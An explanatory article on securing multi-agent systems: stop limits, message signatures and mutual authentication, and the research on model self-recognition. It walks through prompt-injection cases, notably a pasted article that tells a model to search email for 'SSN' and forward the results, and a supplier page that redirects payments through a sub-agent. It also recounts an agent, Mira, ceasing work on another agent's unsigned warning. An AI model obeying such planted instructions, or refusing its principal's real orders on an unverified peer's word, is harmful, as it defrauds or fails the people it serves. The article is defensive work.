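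In its October 2025 spec, OpenAI recommended recording an agent's limits in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that the platform could enforce them. Each record was to include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Sub-agents had to work under the same limits and obey requests to stop.

Requests to stop an agent need less proof than requests to act. If the security team's key can only suspend the purchasing agent, someone who steals it can delay purchases but can't spend money. The company could let any employee pause the agent for an hour. But a false stop can be expensive if a production line is waiting for seals, so a pause with no time limit should require stronger proof.

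### Where labels fail

A signature shows that Ana sent a message, but she may not have written all of it or even read it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes an article on productivity into a chat, unaware that it ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results. The message has the correct role and sender. OpenAI wants the model to help with the article and ask whether the user intended the instruction at the end.

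Agents relay hostile text more often than people do because they read more of it. Suppose a supplier's web page says that customers must now pay into a new account, and a sub-agent summarizes this as "Payment should go to the new account." The orchestrating agent receives a correctly signed message from a trusted sub-agent, in the sub-agent's own words. The label "sub-agent, verified" is accurate, but it doesn't show that the instruction came from the web page. The software can mark everything the sub-agent writes after visiting the page as influenced by an outside source, but that mark would soon apply to nearly all of its output.

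The model may also ignore a correct label. Shapira and colleagues point out that a language model processes instructions and data alike as tokens, the small units of text that make up its input. The label is more text in the same input, and the model has only learned to give it weight. Suppose the model disregards a label in 2 percent of attacks, and the agent meets 200 attacks a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

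1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

or 98 percent. Halving the failure rate to 1 percent only lowers this to 87 percent. The approval step is useful because it doesn't depend on the model. If the program in step 5 requires Ana's approval for a new bank account, the model can be wrong about the label and the payment still won't go through without her.

This protection covers only actions the program classifies as high-impact. An attacker who gets the agent to place twenty small orders, or to choose a slightly worse supplier every time, may never trigger a request for approval.

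### Could agents recognize one another?

A sub-agent could try to verify the orchestrating agent without a signature, by asking about a job they did together in May or by recognizing the way it writes.

Shared knowledge has the same weaknesses as a password in the context window, and some extra ones. The supplier and anyone who has read the emails also know what Ana's company ordered in May. A copy of the orchestrating agent has the same memories as the original. An impostor can also repeat an answer it has overheard or relay the question to the real agent.

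Recognition by style would require a model to tell its own writing, or a colleague's, from other text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three studies with conflicting results on whether models can recognize their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to do this and can become very good at it with additional training. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models picked whichever answer they thought was best. Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance and others did not.

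*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could recognize text they had written and name the model that wrote a given text. Their accuracy was rarely better than chance. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and the models' guesses strongly favored the GPT and Claude families, apparently because they associated good writing with them. An impostor could therefore pass as Claude by writing well, and an agent running on a less famous model might fail to recognize its own messages.

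Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews studies that used different prompts and different kinds of text, including summaries and continuations. It also describes how Ackerman and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that is linked to self-recognition. Adjusting the activity along this direction let them make the model claim or deny having written any text they chose. Someone who controls the machine running a model could do the same, so the model's answer is poor evidence even when the model can recognize its own writing.

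Better self-recognition would not help much, because it would identify only the model, and a thief's agent may run on the same one. A genuine orchestrating agent may also use a different model from its sub-agents, in which case it would fail the test.

### Authentication in both directions

Signatures avoid these problems because they depend on a key and not on what an agent remembers or how it writes. The two agents' software can authenticate each other like this:

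1. The orchestrating agent's software sends its name and a fresh random number.
2. The sub-agent's software adds its own name and random number, signs all four values and sends them back.
3. The orchestrating agent's software looks up the sub-agent's public key in the company's registry, checks the signature and then signs the same four values.
4. The sub-agent's software looks up the orchestrating agent's key and checks that signature.

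The orchestrating agent and the sub-agent each need to prove their identity to the other. If only one does, an impostor could pose as the other. A false orchestrating agent could give the sub-agent tasks, and a false sub-agent could return a made-up quote and the details of a fraudulent account.

The signatures have to cover the names as well as the numbers. If the agents instead shared a single secret key and proved they had it by encrypting each other's random numbers, an impostor without the key could trick the sub-agent into answering its own challenge. The impostor would open a second connection to the sub-agent, send back the number it had just received, and return the sub-agent's answer on the first connection. Separate keys and names in the signed data prevent this because an answer from the sub-agent can't pass as one from the orchestrating agent.

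Separate key pairs are also easier to manage than shared secrets. If every two agents in a group of 50 shared a different secret, the company would need 1,225 secrets (50 × 49 / 2), compared with 50 key pairs.

The four steps prove only who was there at the start. Mutual TLS also encrypts the messages that follow, so nobody can insert text later. When agents communicate through a group chat, a queue or a shared memory store, a secure connection protects a message only until it arrives there. The sender therefore has to sign each message so that an agent reading it later can still check who wrote it.

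Agents should require a signature even on helpful messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Mira moved a file for a researcher who had made the same request to another agent, Doug. Doug warned Mira on Discord that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop complying. The warning improved Mira's security, but an attacker could send Ana's agents a similar warning about her. If they accepted it without a signature, they might start refusing her real orders.
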